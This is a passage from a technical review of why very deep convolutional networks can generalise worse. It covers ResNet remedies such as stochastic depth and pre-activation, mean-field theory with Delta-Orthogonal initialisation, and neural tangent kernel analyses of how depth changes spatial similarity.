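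Extra depth may cause overfitting even when it adds no weights. *Understanding Deep Architectures using a Recursive Convolutional Network* (2013) describes networks whose layers all share one set of weights, so adding a layer does not add weights. More layers generally helped, but on CIFAR-10 the test error rose slightly at 8 layers while the training error was still falling, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

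Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, separated the effect of the architecture from that of training. They drew networks with random weights and kept only those that classified every training image correctly. Because these networks were never trained, their average test accuracy reflects the architecture alone. Peleg and Hein compared it with the accuracy of networks of the same shape trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of updating the weights batch by batch. The time needed for random search grows exponentially with the number of training images, so they used only two classes, such as the digits 0 and 7 or birds and ships, and at most a few dozen training images.

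Adding layers lowered the test accuracy of the randomly drawn networks in every setting. For the trained networks, it lowered accuracy or made no difference. Random deep networks were also less likely than shallow ones to fit the training images, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that deeper networks compute more complex functions. Because both kinds of network got worse in a similar way, they attribute the harm to the architecture. This is the best support for a refined version of the capacity explanation, in which a deeper architecture makes bad functions more common among those that fit the data. But the networks had only a handful of layers, and Peleg and Hein expect depth to help when there is enough data.

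Their experiments also show that training can affect test accuracy among networks with zero training error. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6 per cent from one choice of starting weights and 96.3 per cent from another, although every network fitted all 16 images. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from randomly drawn networks that already fitted the data, further training improved test accuracy in almost all cases.

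*Deep lifts* (October 2026) proves that if a narrower network of the same depth can fit the data in a sufficiently stable way, then a wide network drawn at random from those that fit the data is unlikely to have a high test error. The probability of a high test error shrinks exponentially with the number of correctly labelled examples. This helps explain why extra width can be harmless, but it leaves the effect of depth open because the two networks are equally deep.

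In their first paper, Nichani and colleagues had proposed a different account, using a small example. The training set is two 6 × 6 colour images, one with a blue pixel in the upper left corner and one with a red pixel there. The 200 test images each have a blue or red pixel somewhere in the lower right quarter. The networks are linear convolutional networks, meaning they have no ReLUs. All of them classified both training images correctly. The 5-layer networks also classified every test image correctly in all five runs, but networks with 20 or more layers had a test accuracy of about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

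The deep networks had moved towards the minimum-norm solution, the linear function with the smallest weights that still fits both training images. That function depends only on the corner pixel, so it ignores the part of the image where the test pixels appear. The shallow convolutional network had learned to detect blue and red anywhere. By the usual measure, the deep networks had found a simpler function than the shallow one, but it generalised worse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that deep networks overfit because their functions are too complex, although nobody has shown that deep non-linear networks behave like this linear example. The 2021 paper replaces the minimum-norm account with a theory based on kernels.

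Depth also influences what a network learns from a single training example. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, trained networks to reproduce one image. The networks tended to learn either the identity function, which reproduces any image, or a constant function, which returns the training image whatever the input. Both fit the example perfectly. Convolutional networks of up to 10 layers could learn the identity from that one image.

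### How much the recipe matters

Squared loss cannot be the only cause of the U shape, because the Fully-Conv Nets, which were trained with cross-entropy and a different optimiser, also lost accuracy. It is unknown how much squared loss contributed in the ResNets, because all of them were trained with it.

Weak regularisation is a stronger candidate explanation. Nichani and colleagues list no weight decay in their table of settings. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero, and most training recipes include it. But He and colleagues used weight decay, image crops and flips in 2015, and their 1,202-layer network still did worse than their 110-layer one.

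Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, tested a regulariser designed for very deep ResNets. For each batch of training images, the method skips a random set of residual blocks and passes the signal straight along their skip connections. The output of block ℓ is

H(ℓ) = ReLU(b · f(H(ℓ − 1)) + H(ℓ − 1))

where f is the block's convolutional branch and b is 1 with probability p(ℓ) and 0 otherwise. The probability of keeping a block falls in a straight line, from nearly 1 for the first block to 0.5 for the last, because later blocks build on the features from earlier ones. In a 1,202-layer network, which has 600 blocks, about 450 are active in an average update. At test time all the blocks are active, with each branch's output multiplied by its p(ℓ).

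Huang and colleagues repeated the 1,202-layer experiment with and without this method. In the same year, He, Zhang and colleagues tried a different remedy in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016). In the original ResNet, a ReLU follows each addition and sets negative values on the main path to zero. With a thousand layers this happens often, and training error falls very slowly at first. The new design, called pre-activation, moves batch normalisation and the ReLU in front of the convolutions, inside the branch, so that nothing alters the signal on the main path. It uses the same components in a different order.

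The test errors on CIFAR-10 were:

| Experiment | 110 or 164 layers | 1,001 or 1,202 layers | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 2015 | 6.61% (110) | 7.93% (1,202) | +1.32 |
| Huang and colleagues, all blocks active | 6.41% (110) | 6.67% (1,202) | +0.26 |
| Huang and colleagues, stochastic depth | 5.25% (110) | 4.91% (1,202) | −0.34 |
| He and colleagues, 2016, original design | 5.93% (164) | 7.61% (1,001) | +1.68 |
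| He and colleagues, 2016, pre-activation | 5.46% (164) | 4.92% (1,001) | −0.54 |

Stochastic depth removed the accuracy loss. It is less certain that 1,202 layers are better than 110, because the lead of 0.34 points is not much larger than the variation between runs.

The second row shows that even without stochastic depth, the 1,202-layer network of Huang and colleagues had a test error 1.26 points lower than the 2015 network of the same size, and most of the penalty for depth was gone. Huang and colleagues trained for 300 epochs, about twice as long, and warmed up at a lower learning rate for ten epochs. They also reported the test error from the epoch with the lowest error on 5,000 held-out images, which hides any overfitting that sets in later. They did not test which of these changes mattered.

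Ordinary changes to the training recipe can shift a 110-layer ResNet's test error by about as much as adding a thousand layers did in 2015. *Residual Networks of Residual Networks* (2016) reports a test error of 5.43 per cent for a 110-layer ResNet, more than a percentage point below the 2015 average, and concludes that overfitting on CIFAR-10 "is not critical".

The success of stochastic depth does not prove that the problem was overfitting, because the method both regularises the network and shortens the path that gradients travel. It regularises because each update trains a different sub-network and the final network acts like an average of many. With the shorter path, Huang and colleagues measured larger gradients in an early layer throughout training. On the larger ImageNet dataset, stochastic depth gave no benefit: after 120 epochs, a 152-layer ResNet had an error of 21.98 per cent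 with it and 21.78 per cent without. This is consistent with regularisation, which helps less when data are plentiful. However, dropout, a standard regulariser, brought practically no improvement to the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

Pre-activation is equally ambiguous. At 110 and 164 layers, it ended with slightly higher training loss and lower test error, which looks like regularisation. At 1,001 layers, it made the training loss fall much faster from the start and reach the lowest value of any network in the paper. The result still rules out the number of weights alone as the cause of the accuracy loss, because the 1,001-layer networks with the old and new designs both had 10.2 million weights and only the old one was worse than its 164-layer counterpart. The new design's result is also a counterexample to the advice of Nichani and colleagues to reduce depth once a network is near or past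 the interpolation threshold.

Extra depth can still raise validation error with either remedy. *Learning Strict Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2018) reports that the validation error of pre-activation ResNets on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.66 per cent at 200 layers to 5.96 per cent at 254. The original ResNet design also seems to overfit on ImageNet, where a 200-layer network had lower training error than a 152-layer one but higher validation error (21.8 against 21.3 per cent). With pre-activation, the 200-layer network had the lower validation error (20.7 against 21.1 per cent).

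These repairs do not apply directly to plain networks. Stochastic depth needs a skip connection to carry the signal past a missing block. He and colleagues point out in the 2016 paper that the choice between the two designs exists only where branches meet. In a single chain, convolutions, normalisation and ReLUs alternate, so it makes no difference whether one counts a ReLU as the end of one layer or the start of the next.

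## The view that very deep convolution loses spatial detail

The deepest plain networks of Nichani and colleagues did no better on new images than a fully connected network, whose design doesn't account for which pixels are next to each other. One possible reason is that long stacks of convolutions remove the spatial information that makes convolution useful. Each layer mixes values from neighbouring positions, so many layers in a row may average away the differences between parts of an image.

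Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) expressed this idea mathematically in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* and tested it on plain networks of up to 10,000 layers. They studied signal propagation, which is how gradients and the differences between inputs grow or shrink from layer to layer in an untrained network.

### Signals in a network with random weights

To keep the notation short, Xiao and colleagues use a one-dimensional image, a row of n positions in which the last is next to the first. In each channel of a layer, h(α) is the number computed at position α before the activation function φ is applied. Their experiments use tanh for φ, which maps any number to between −1 and 1 and is almost linear near zero. The kernel covers 2k + 1 positions. The starting weights are random, with a variance set by σ_w² and spread evenly over the kernel. Each channel also has a random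 bias, a constant added to its output, with variance σ_b².

With many channels, the values h follow a Gaussian distribution, so their covariances describe them completely. Write C(α, α′) for the average of h(α)h(α′) over the random weights. One layer changes it as follows:

C_next(α, α′) = σ_b² + σ_w² · 1/(2k + 1) · Σ E[φ(h(α + β)) φ(h(α′ + β))]

The sum runs over the kernel offsets β from −k to k, and E denotes the average over the random weights. The activation function first acts on each pair of positions separately. The kernel then averages the results over 2k + 1 neighbouring pairs, shifting both positions together. Fully connected networks have a step like the first but do not average over neighbouring pairs.

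After many layers, the covariances settle at a fixed point, where every position has the same variance and every two positions have the same correlation. Which fixed point they reach depends on

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(h)²]

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. This is the average factor by which a layer multiplies the square of a small change in its input. It does the same to gradients on their way back.

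- If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase. Differences shrink, all positions drift towards the same value, and gradients vanish.
- If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase. Positions with nearly equal values become unrelated, and gradients explode.
- The critical line, where χ₁ = 1, separates the two.

Small departures of χ₁ from 1 have a large effect in deep networks. Over 100 layers, χ₁ = 0.9 shrinks the squared gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, and χ₁ = 1.1 enlarges it about 14,000 times. Xiao and colleagues measured the gradients of a random 100-layer convolutional network and found the exponential decay and growth that the formula predicts.

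Near the fixed point, each layer multiplies the remaining deviation by a constant χ, so the deviation falls as e^(−l/ξ) after l layers, with

ξ = −1 / ln χ

The depth scale ξ is roughly the number of layers through which a signal can travel. It is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ = 0.99, and it becomes infinite on the critical line. Xiao and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 600 layers on MNIST with many weight variances. Training succeeded up to a depth of roughly six times ξ, so a calculation about random weights predicted quite well which networks would train.

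### One depth scale for each spatial frequency

Convolutional and fully connected networks have the same two phases and the same critical line, but convolutional networks also average over neighbouring pairs.

Take all pairs of positions a fixed distance apart, such as (1, 3), (2, 4), (3, 5) and so on. In a real image, the covariance varies along this row of pairs, because some parts of the image contain more structure than others. Any such variation is a sum of waves. Suppose one wave completes m cycles over the n positions, so that it advances by an angle δ = 2πm/n from one pair to the next. A kernel three positions wide replaces each value by the average of itself and its two neighbours:

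[cos(θ − δ) + cos θ + cos(θ + δ)] / 3 = cos θ · (1 + 2 cos δ) / 3

The wave keeps its shape, but its height is multiplied by (1 + 2 cos δ)/3. This factor is 1 for a uniform pattern (m = 0) and less than 1 in absolute value for every other wave. Each spatial frequency therefore has its own depth scale, and on the critical line this scale is infinite only for uniform patterns.

For an image of 8 positions, the slowest non-uniform wave has one cycle, and its factor is

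(1 + 2 cos(2π/8)) / 3 ≈ 0.80

The wave with one cycle keeps about 11 per cent of its height after 10 layers and about 0.002 per cent after 50. Its depth scale, the number of layers over which its height falls by a factor of e, is 4.6. Waves with two or four cycles lose two thirds of their height in every layer, and the wave with three cycles loses even more.

The uniform patterns still contain information about how similar two positions a given distance apart are, averaged over the whole image, but lose where in the image those similarities occur.

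In two dimensions, a 3 × 3 kernel multiplies the factors for the two directions, so the slowest non-uniform wave on an 8 × 8 grid also shrinks by 0.80 per layer. The size of the grid makes a large difference:

| Grid width | Factor per layer | Depth scale | Left after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.805 | 4.6 layers | 0.00002 |
| 16 | 0.949 | 19 layers | 0.07 |
| 32 | 0.987 | 78 layers | 0.52 |

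A 50-layer network that keeps its 32 × 32 grid should therefore retain about half of the coarsest spatial pattern, while one that shrinks the image to 8 × 8 at the start should lose almost all of it. The plain networks of Nichani and colleagues worked on 16 × 16 images without downsampling, so by this calculation they should lose spatial detail over a few dozen layers.

### Perfect training accuracy and falling test accuracy

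Testing this idea requires very deep networks that fit their training images, because otherwise a failure to train would hide the effect. Initializing on the critical line is not enough to make such networks trainable, because it fixes only the average of the squared factors by which a layer stretches different directions of its input. If each layer stretches some directions a little and shrinks others, then after thousands of layers the signal is enormous along a few directions and has nearly vanished along most.

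Xiao and colleagues wanted the network to preserve length in every direction, a property called dynamical isometry. This required orthogonal kernels, which leave the norm of any input unchanged. They built these kernels with a method from the wavelet literature that starts from a 1 × 1 identity kernel, widens it step by step by combining it with 2 × 2 blocks of random projection matrices, and then multiplies the result by a random orthogonal matrix. Tanh also helps preserve length because its slope is close to 1 for small signals.

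On MNIST, a 4,000-layer plain network with ordinary Gaussian weights on the critical line was still below 60 per cent accuracy after about 60 epochs. With orthogonal kernels and the same weight variance, it passed 60 per cent in one epoch and reached 95 per cent in about seven.

Xiao and colleagues then trained plain tanh networks with orthogonal kernels and 32 to 8,192 layers on CIFAR-10. All reached 100 per cent training accuracy except the deepest, whose training they stopped early. Test accuracy fell as depth increased, to about 70 per cent at 2,048 layers, and the deepest network did only marginally better than a fully connected one.

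This is overfitting. But if the cause is that non-uniform patterns fade, changing how the initial weights are spread over the kernel should change the result, even though the capacity stays the same.

Xiao and colleagues tested this with Gaussian weights. They moved the variance in five steps from the centre of the kernel to an even spread over all its positions, keeping every network on the critical line. The more variance sits in the centre, the more slowly the waves fade. With 95 per cent of it in the centre of a three-wide kernel, the slowest wave on 8 positions shrinks by a factor of 0.985 per layer, compared with 0.80 for an even spread, and almost half of it survives 50 layers. From about 35 layers on, the test accuracies separated in the predicted order, falling faster with depth in networks whose variance was more evenly spread.

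This is the strongest evidence for the spatial-detail view, because the networks in the comparison differ only in their random starting weights.

### Delta-Orthogonal initialisation

If all the variance sits in the centre, the factor is 1 for every wave and no pattern fades. Combining this with orthogonality gives the Delta-Orthogonal initialisation. For a kernel with at least as many output channels as input channels, it works as follows:

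1. Set every weight in the kernel to zero.
2. Draw a random matrix H with one row per input channel and one column per output channel, whose rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.
3. Write H into the central position of the kernel, so that the central weight from input channel i to output channel j is H(i, j).
4. Scale the weights and choose the bias variance so that the network lies on the critical line.

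At the start of training, a 3 × 3 layer of this kind mixes the channels at each position but does not mix positions, so the network begins without any spatial averaging. The layer's kernel is a random version of the identity kernel in the construction of He and colleagues. Its eight outer positions start at zero, but training can change them, so the network has the same capacity as before.

With this initialisation, Xiao and colleagues trained plain tanh networks of 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 layers, without skip connections or batch normalisation. The number of training epochs did not depend on depth. The 10,000-layer network reached 99 per cent test accuracy on MNIST and 82 per cent on CIFAR-10.

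The 10,000-layer network's 82 per cent accuracy is hard to reconcile with the idea that very deep networks do badly because they have too many weights. The networks with more than 256 layers had 128 channels, so each 3 × 3 layer had 147,456 weights. The 10,000-layer network therefore had about 1.5 billion weights, or 29,000 per training image. It was 12 percentage points more accurate than the 2,048-layer network with evenly spread orthogonal kernels, which had a fifth as many weights.

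But 82 per cent is a poor result for CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues shrank the images to 8 × 8 in the first three layers to save computation, and left out common techniques such as lowering the learning rate during training. A 50-layer network without the early downsampling reached 89.9 per cent, about the same as the best tanh network they could find in the literature (89.82 per cent). The 18-layer plain ReLU network of Kornblith and colleagues scored 94.8 per cent.

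Test accuracy also stopped improving with extra depth, levelling off somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers. Xiao and colleagues concluded that they had removed the main obstacles to training plain networks of any depth, and that skip connections and batch normalisation probably improve what a network learns as well as making it easier to train.

### What very deep kernels can still learn

The 2018 theory covers only the state of a network before training. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to trained networks in the limit of infinite width, using the neural tangent kernel. For two images x and x′, this kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output:

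Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

It measures how much a training step on one image changes the output for the other. The version for convolutional networks is the CNTK, and Nichani and colleagues used it for their 2021 theory of linear convolutional networks. In an infinitely wide network the kernel does not change during training, so there is a formula for the average prediction of a fully trained network:

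predictions = Θ(test, train) · Θ(train, train)⁻¹ · labels

Two quantities then describe a very deep network. The first is the condition number of Θ(train, train), the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, and training time grows with it. The second is how much the predictions depend on the test image. If the kernel has the same value for every pair of different images, the network makes the same prediction for every test image and has learned nothing that generalises.

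For fully connected networks, and for convolutional ones without pooling, the results at great depth are:

| | Ordered phase | Critical line | Chaotic phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number | grows exponentially | settles at (m + 2)/2 | settles at 1 |
| Dependence on the test image | remains | falls as 1/depth | falls exponentially |

In the ordered phase, very deep networks take exponentially long to train, although what they learn would generalise. In the chaotic phase, they train easily but memorise the training images. When Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks of finite width on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, those deep in the chaotic phase reached perfect training accuracy but only about 10 per cent test accuracy, which is chance level.

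Networks on the critical line can train at any depth, and their ability to generalise declines slowly with depth. Xiao and colleagues say this is why networks with thousands of layers could still generalise in 2018.

The convolutional neural tangent kernel (CNTK) also has components at different spatial frequencies. The non-uniform components shrink exponentially faster than the uniform one, so a very deep convolutional network has almost the same kernel as a fully connected network. Infinitely wide networks with the same kernel make the same average predictions, and Xiao and colleagues use this to explain the falling test accuracy in the 2018 experiment.

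The match is exact only for networks that feed every position separately into the last layer. The 2018 networks averaged over positions first, and this pooling changes the kernel. On the critical line, pooling over d positions multiplies the condition number by about d, which makes very deep networks slower to fit. With 1,000 training images and an 8 × 8 grid, the condition number rises from about 500 to about 32,000. Pooling may also delay the loss of generalisation, because it can make the part of the prediction that depends on the image up to d times larger. In part of the ordered phase, networks without pooling had much higher test accuracy than networks with it, contrary to the common belief that pooling helps.

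A large gap in the theory is that it assumes a fixed kernel, so the network does not learn new features during training as real networks do. Xiao and colleagues note that the kernel often does not match the network when the network is too narrow or the learning rate is large. They also leave open how much the non-uniform patterns matter for test accuracy, which is the central question for the spatial-detail view.

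### ReLU, batch normalisation and trained networks

One objection is that the plain networks in the original dispute use ReLU and batch normalisation, whereas the 10,000-layer networks use tanh and no normalisation. Results about random weights may also have little bearing on a network after thousands of updates.

Part of the theory should also apply to networks with leaky ReLU and batch normalisation. The averaging over neighbouring positions comes from spreading the variance of the starting weights evenly over the kernel, as standard initialisations do, and does not depend on the activation function. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel as a whole, so it presumably cannot restore fine patterns relative to coarse ones. The results of Nichani and colleagues fit this, since their plain networks used leaky ReLU and batch normalisation.

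But ReLU adds a second loss that Delta-Orthogonal kernels do not prevent. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* that when all of a kernel's weight is at its centre, the theory of fully connected networks applies at each position. They argue that in most deep networks the distance between two outputs barely depends on the distance between the two inputs, which leads to slow training, poor generalisation or both.

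For a ReLU network on the critical line, the cosine similarity c between the activations of two images changes in each layer to

c + [√(1 − c²) − c · arccos c] / π

Two unrelated images start at c = 0. Applying the formula at each layer raises c to 0.32 after one layer, about 0.99 after 50 and about 0.996 after 100. The images become nearly indistinguishable without any spatial averaging.

Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, tested such networks on ImageNet. All their networks started from Delta-Orthogonal kernels. They trained them either with SGD or with K-FAC, an optimiser that also estimates the curvature of the loss. The top-1 validation accuracies of networks without skip connections were:

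| Optimiser | Normalisation | 50 layers | 101 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC | none | 72.6% | 71.8% |
| K-FAC | batch | 72.8% | 67.6% |
| SGD | none | 63.7% | 41.6% |
| SGD | batch | 72.6% | 43.4% |

Accuracy fell with depth in every row, so starting without spatial averaging does not prevent the loss in a ReLU network. The size of the fall depended heavily on the optimiser, which suggests that much of it was a failure to train. Replacing ReLU with a specially tuned leaky ReLU removed most of the drop. With K-FAC, accuracy was then 74.6 per cent at 50 layers and 74.2 per cent at 101.

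Batch normalisation is a further problem for the theory, because the result of Yang and colleagues means that no weight variance puts a batch-normalised ReLU network on a critical line.

*Deep Isometric Learning for Visual Recognition* (Qi, You and colleagues, 2020) gives a rough idea of how much the centred start helps in networks closer to ordinary practice. Qi and colleagues trained 34-layer plain networks on ImageNet without normalisation. Their best version, which reached 70.45 per cent accuracy, combined kernels that start as the identity, a penalty that keeps the kernels close to orthogonal during training, and a ReLU whose threshold starts at −1 instead of 0. Accuracy fell to 68.50 per cent with standard starting weights instead of identity kernels, and to 46.83 per cent with an ordinary ReLU instead of the shifted one. The latter is well below the 63.09 per cent of a plain network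 with none of the three changes. Qi and colleagues attribute the larger drop to ReLU, which removes part of the signal in every layer when the kernels do not amplify it.

At 34 layers, the centred initialisation made a difference of about two points, and the activation function more than twenty. The initialisation's effect is modest, but 34 layers is close to the depth at which Xiao and colleagues first saw the initialisations give different results, and ImageNet networks process larger grids for much of their depth.

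Qi and colleagues also suggest that one reason for the low accuracy of the 2018 networks is that kernels that start out orthogonal need not remain so during training. Their own network lost about two points without the orthogonality penalty. But the penalty did not make greater depth useful. Accuracy was 70.45 per cent at 34 layers, 70.73 at 50 and 70.38 at 101, levelling off as it had for Xiao and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

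A more direct test would repeat the 2018 comparison with batch-normalised ReLU networks of equal depth and width, some with evenly spread starting weights and some with centred ones. It would report training error as well as test error. If the networks with centred starting weights fitted their training images equally well but generalised better, loss of spatial detail would explain part of the accuracy loss in ordinary plain networks too.

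Later work has mostly used the method for other purposes or changed the network around it. *Sparser, Better, Deeper, Stronger* (2024) uses Delta-Orthogonal kernels to initialize sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. *Optimized Weight Initialization on the Stiefel Manifold for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reports that units in deep, narrow ReLU networks still get stuck at zero with either standard orthogonal or Gaussian weights, and proposes a different orthogonal initialization that keeps more activations positive. In *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (2025), ReLU convolutions with centred kernels train well on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, as long as the network stays close to orthogonal. But each of those layers also passes its input forward, much as a skip connection does, so the result does not show how a plain network would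 behave.

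## A solvable model with a best depth

Adding layers to a real network changes its number of weights, how easily it trains and how much spatial detail it keeps, all at the same time. Nichani and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their 2021 paper by also studying convolutional networks of infinite width. An exact formula gives such a network's predictions after training, and the network fits the training images perfectly at every depth. Its test error still falls and then rises as depth increases. For networks without activation functions, the formula is simple enough to show why.

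### Kernel regression and the CNTK

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that takes two images and returns a number for how similar they are. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new image x as a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training images:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

The coefficients a₁ to aₙ are chosen so that f matches the label of every training image. This gives n equations in n unknowns, which have a unique solution if the matrix of similarities between the training images is invertible.

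Suppose one training image has the label +1 and another has −1. Each has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. The equations give a₁ = 2 and a₂ = −2. A new image with similarities of 0.8 to the first and 0.6 to the second then gets 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4, which puts it in the +1 class. A kernel that made those similarities 0.6 and 0.8 instead would fit both training images equally well but put the new image in the −1 class.

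*Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) connected this method to neural networks. An infinitely wide network trained to convergence with squared loss and very small steps makes the same predictions as kernel regression with its neural tangent kernel, which is the inner product of the network's gradients on two images. The kernel stays fixed during training because each weight needs to change less in a wider network.

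*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first efficient way to calculate the convolutional neural tangent kernel (CNTK) exactly. It also proved that a fully connected ReLU network of large but finite width makes nearly the same predictions as its kernel. The best CNTK in the paper reached 77.43 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Infinite width at every depth

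Nichani and colleagues calculated the CNTK of ReLU networks with filters of size 3 and used it to tell planes from trucks in CIFAR-10, with 250 training images and 250 test images per class. The networks ended in a flattening layer, which gives every position its own weights instead of averaging over positions. The researchers tried zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros, and circular padding, which joins its opposite edges.

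With both kinds of padding, test loss fell up to a critical depth and then rose, and accuracy also worsened beyond that depth. The same pattern appeared in smaller tests with 2, 5 and 10 classes and 100 training images per class, and in a two-class test with pooling instead of flattening. Each result comes from a single run on a small sample, because the calculation takes a lot of compute. A 500-layer CNTK with 500 training and 500 test images took about two days on one GPU.

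Arora and colleagues had already seen a milder version of this effect with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The accuracy of the CNTK with flattening peaked at 66.03 per cent with 6 layers and fell to 64.09 per cent with 21. With pooling, accuracy was about the same at 11 and 21 layers.

In these results, the deeper network must do worse because depth changes the kernel, and with it the similarity between images. The number of weights cannot be the cause, because an infinitely wide network has infinitely many weights whether it has 5 layers or 500. A failure to train cannot be the cause either, since kernel regression fits every training label by construction. Random starting weights, batch normalisation and downsampling also play no part.

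### How depth changes the linear kernel

To see what depth does to the kernel, Nichani and colleagues removed the ReLUs. Take an image that is a row of p pixels with one colour channel. The network is now a linear function of the pixels, and its kernel has the form

K(x, x′) = xᵀΘx′ = Σ Θ(i, j) · x(i) · x′(j)

where the sum runs over all pairs of pixels. The table Θ has one entry per pair, which sets how much light at pixel i in one image counts as a match for light at pixel j in the other. The rule for adding a layer follows in four steps:

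1. A filter of size 3 adds up three copies of its input, one shifted left, one unshifted and one shifted right, each multiplied by its own weight. Write B₁, B₂ and B₃ for the matrices that perform the shifts.
2. At infinite width, the kernel is an average over the random starting weights. These are independent with mean zero, so the product of two different weights averages to zero. The only terms left are those in which both images undergo the same shift.
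3. Each layer therefore replaces Θ with the sum of three shifted copies of itself.
4. Without ReLUs, taking gradients only multiplies this average by a constant that depends on the depth. Constant factors cancel in kernel regression, so they do not affect predictions.

With Θ_D for the table at depth D, the result is

Θ_D = c_D · A(Θ_(D−1)), where A(X) = B₁ᵀXB₁ + B₂ᵀXB₂ + B₃ᵀXB₃

and c_D is a constant. Entry by entry, with zero padding,

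A(X)(i, j) = X(i − 1, j − 1) + X(i, j) + X(i + 1, j + 1)

where entries outside the table count as zero. The operator A never mixes pairs of pixels that are different distances apart, so each distance evolves separately. A network with pooling starts from a table full of ones, because before any convolution it compares only the total brightness of two images. A network with flattening starts from the identity matrix, which compares them pixel by pixel.

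### Four pixels

For a row of four pixels with pooling and zero padding, the entries of Θ grow as follows, leaving out the constants c_D:

| Depth | Each pixel with itself | Neighbours | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5, 8, 8, 5 | 5, 7, 5 | 4, 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 13, 21, 21, 13 | 12, 17, 12 | 8, 8 | 1 |
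| Growth per layer at large depth | × 2.618 | × 2.414 | × 2 | × 1 |

The growth factors are the largest eigenvalues of A for each distance. For pixels m apart in a row of p, the factor is

1 + 2 cos(π / (p − m + 1))

which gives 1 + 2 cos(π/5) = 2.618 for the diagonal and 1 + 2 cos(π/4) = 2.414 for neighbours. Relative to the diagonal, the links between neighbours therefore shrink by a factor of 2.414/2.618 = 0.922, or about 8 per cent per layer. At infinite depth only the diagonal is left, with entries in the proportions (0.59, 0.95, 0.95, 0.59). The kernel then compares each pixel only with the same pixel in the other image and gives less weight to the edges.

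The fading comes from the zeros around the image. When a shift moves either pixel of a pair past the edge, that term drops out of the sum. Pairs that are farther apart have fewer positions where both pixels are inside the image, so they fade more in each layer.

A single training image shows what this does to predictions. Suppose only pixel 1 is lit and the label is 1. For a test image with only pixel j lit, kernel regression predicts Θ(1, j)/Θ(1, 1). Suppose also that the true rule is 1 for light in the left half (pixels 1 and 2) and 0 for light in the right half. The predictions and their total squared error are:

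| Depth | Pixel 1 lit | Pixel 2 lit | Pixel 3 lit | Pixel 4 lit | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

Networks of every depth fit the training image exactly. The shallowest treats light the same wherever it appears, and the deepest responds only to the pixel it saw in training, much like the deep linear networks in the 2020 toy experiment with coloured corner pixels. Six layers do best here because at that depth the kernel spreads what the network learned over about the right distance for this rule, and a different rule would have a different best depth.

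The links fade much more slowly in larger images. By the same formula, the link between neighbouring pixels weakens by 1.1 per cent per layer in a row of 8 pixels, but by only 0.02 per cent in a row of 32, where it takes about 3,600 layers to halve. The link between pixels 16 apart in a row of 32 halves in about 80 layers. In a network that keeps its full 32-pixel grid, a few dozen extra layers would therefore weaken the links between distant pixels but barely affect those between neighbours.

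Nichani and colleagues did the two-dimensional calculation for 28 × 28 images with pooling. They plotted the leading eigenvector of Θ, the pixel pattern the kernel weights most heavily. At small depths it was an average over much of the image, at intermediate depths a smaller patch, and at large depths a single pixel.

### Circular padding

With circular padding, a shift never pushes a pixel out of the image, so no pixel's contribution fades. The table of ones and the identity matrix are eigenvectors of A, and each layer only multiplies them by 3, so the kernel is the same at every depth. With pooling, it depends only on the total brightness of each image. With flattening, it is the ordinary inner product xᵀx′, which is also the kernel of a linear fully connected network. This agrees with the result of Xiao and colleagues that very deep convolutional networks with circular padding and flattening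 have the same kernel as fully connected ones.

With flattening, zero padding also has no links to weaken, because the table starts as the identity and stays diagonal. Depth then changes only the relative weight of the pixels. In the linear model, the shift from averaging the whole image to comparing single pixels requires both pooling and zero padding.

### Bias, variance and the best kernel

The four-pixel example has a best depth because its true rule has a certain spatial scale. Nichani and colleagues made this more general by asking which Θ gives the lowest test error. They assumed n training examples with p features each, where n is smaller than p. The features have covariance matrix Σ, and the labels are

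y = xᵀβ + noise

where β is the true predictor and the noise has variance σ². Since there are more features than examples, many linear functions fit the labels exactly. Kernel regression with Θ chooses

f(x) = xᵀΘXᵀ(XΘXᵀ)⁻¹Y

where X holds the training examples and Y their labels. The expected error of this function on new examples is the sum of two parts. The bias is the error that would remain without noise in the labels, and the variance is the error that comes from fitting the noise.

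The variance satisfies

variance ≥ σ² · n / (p − n − 1)

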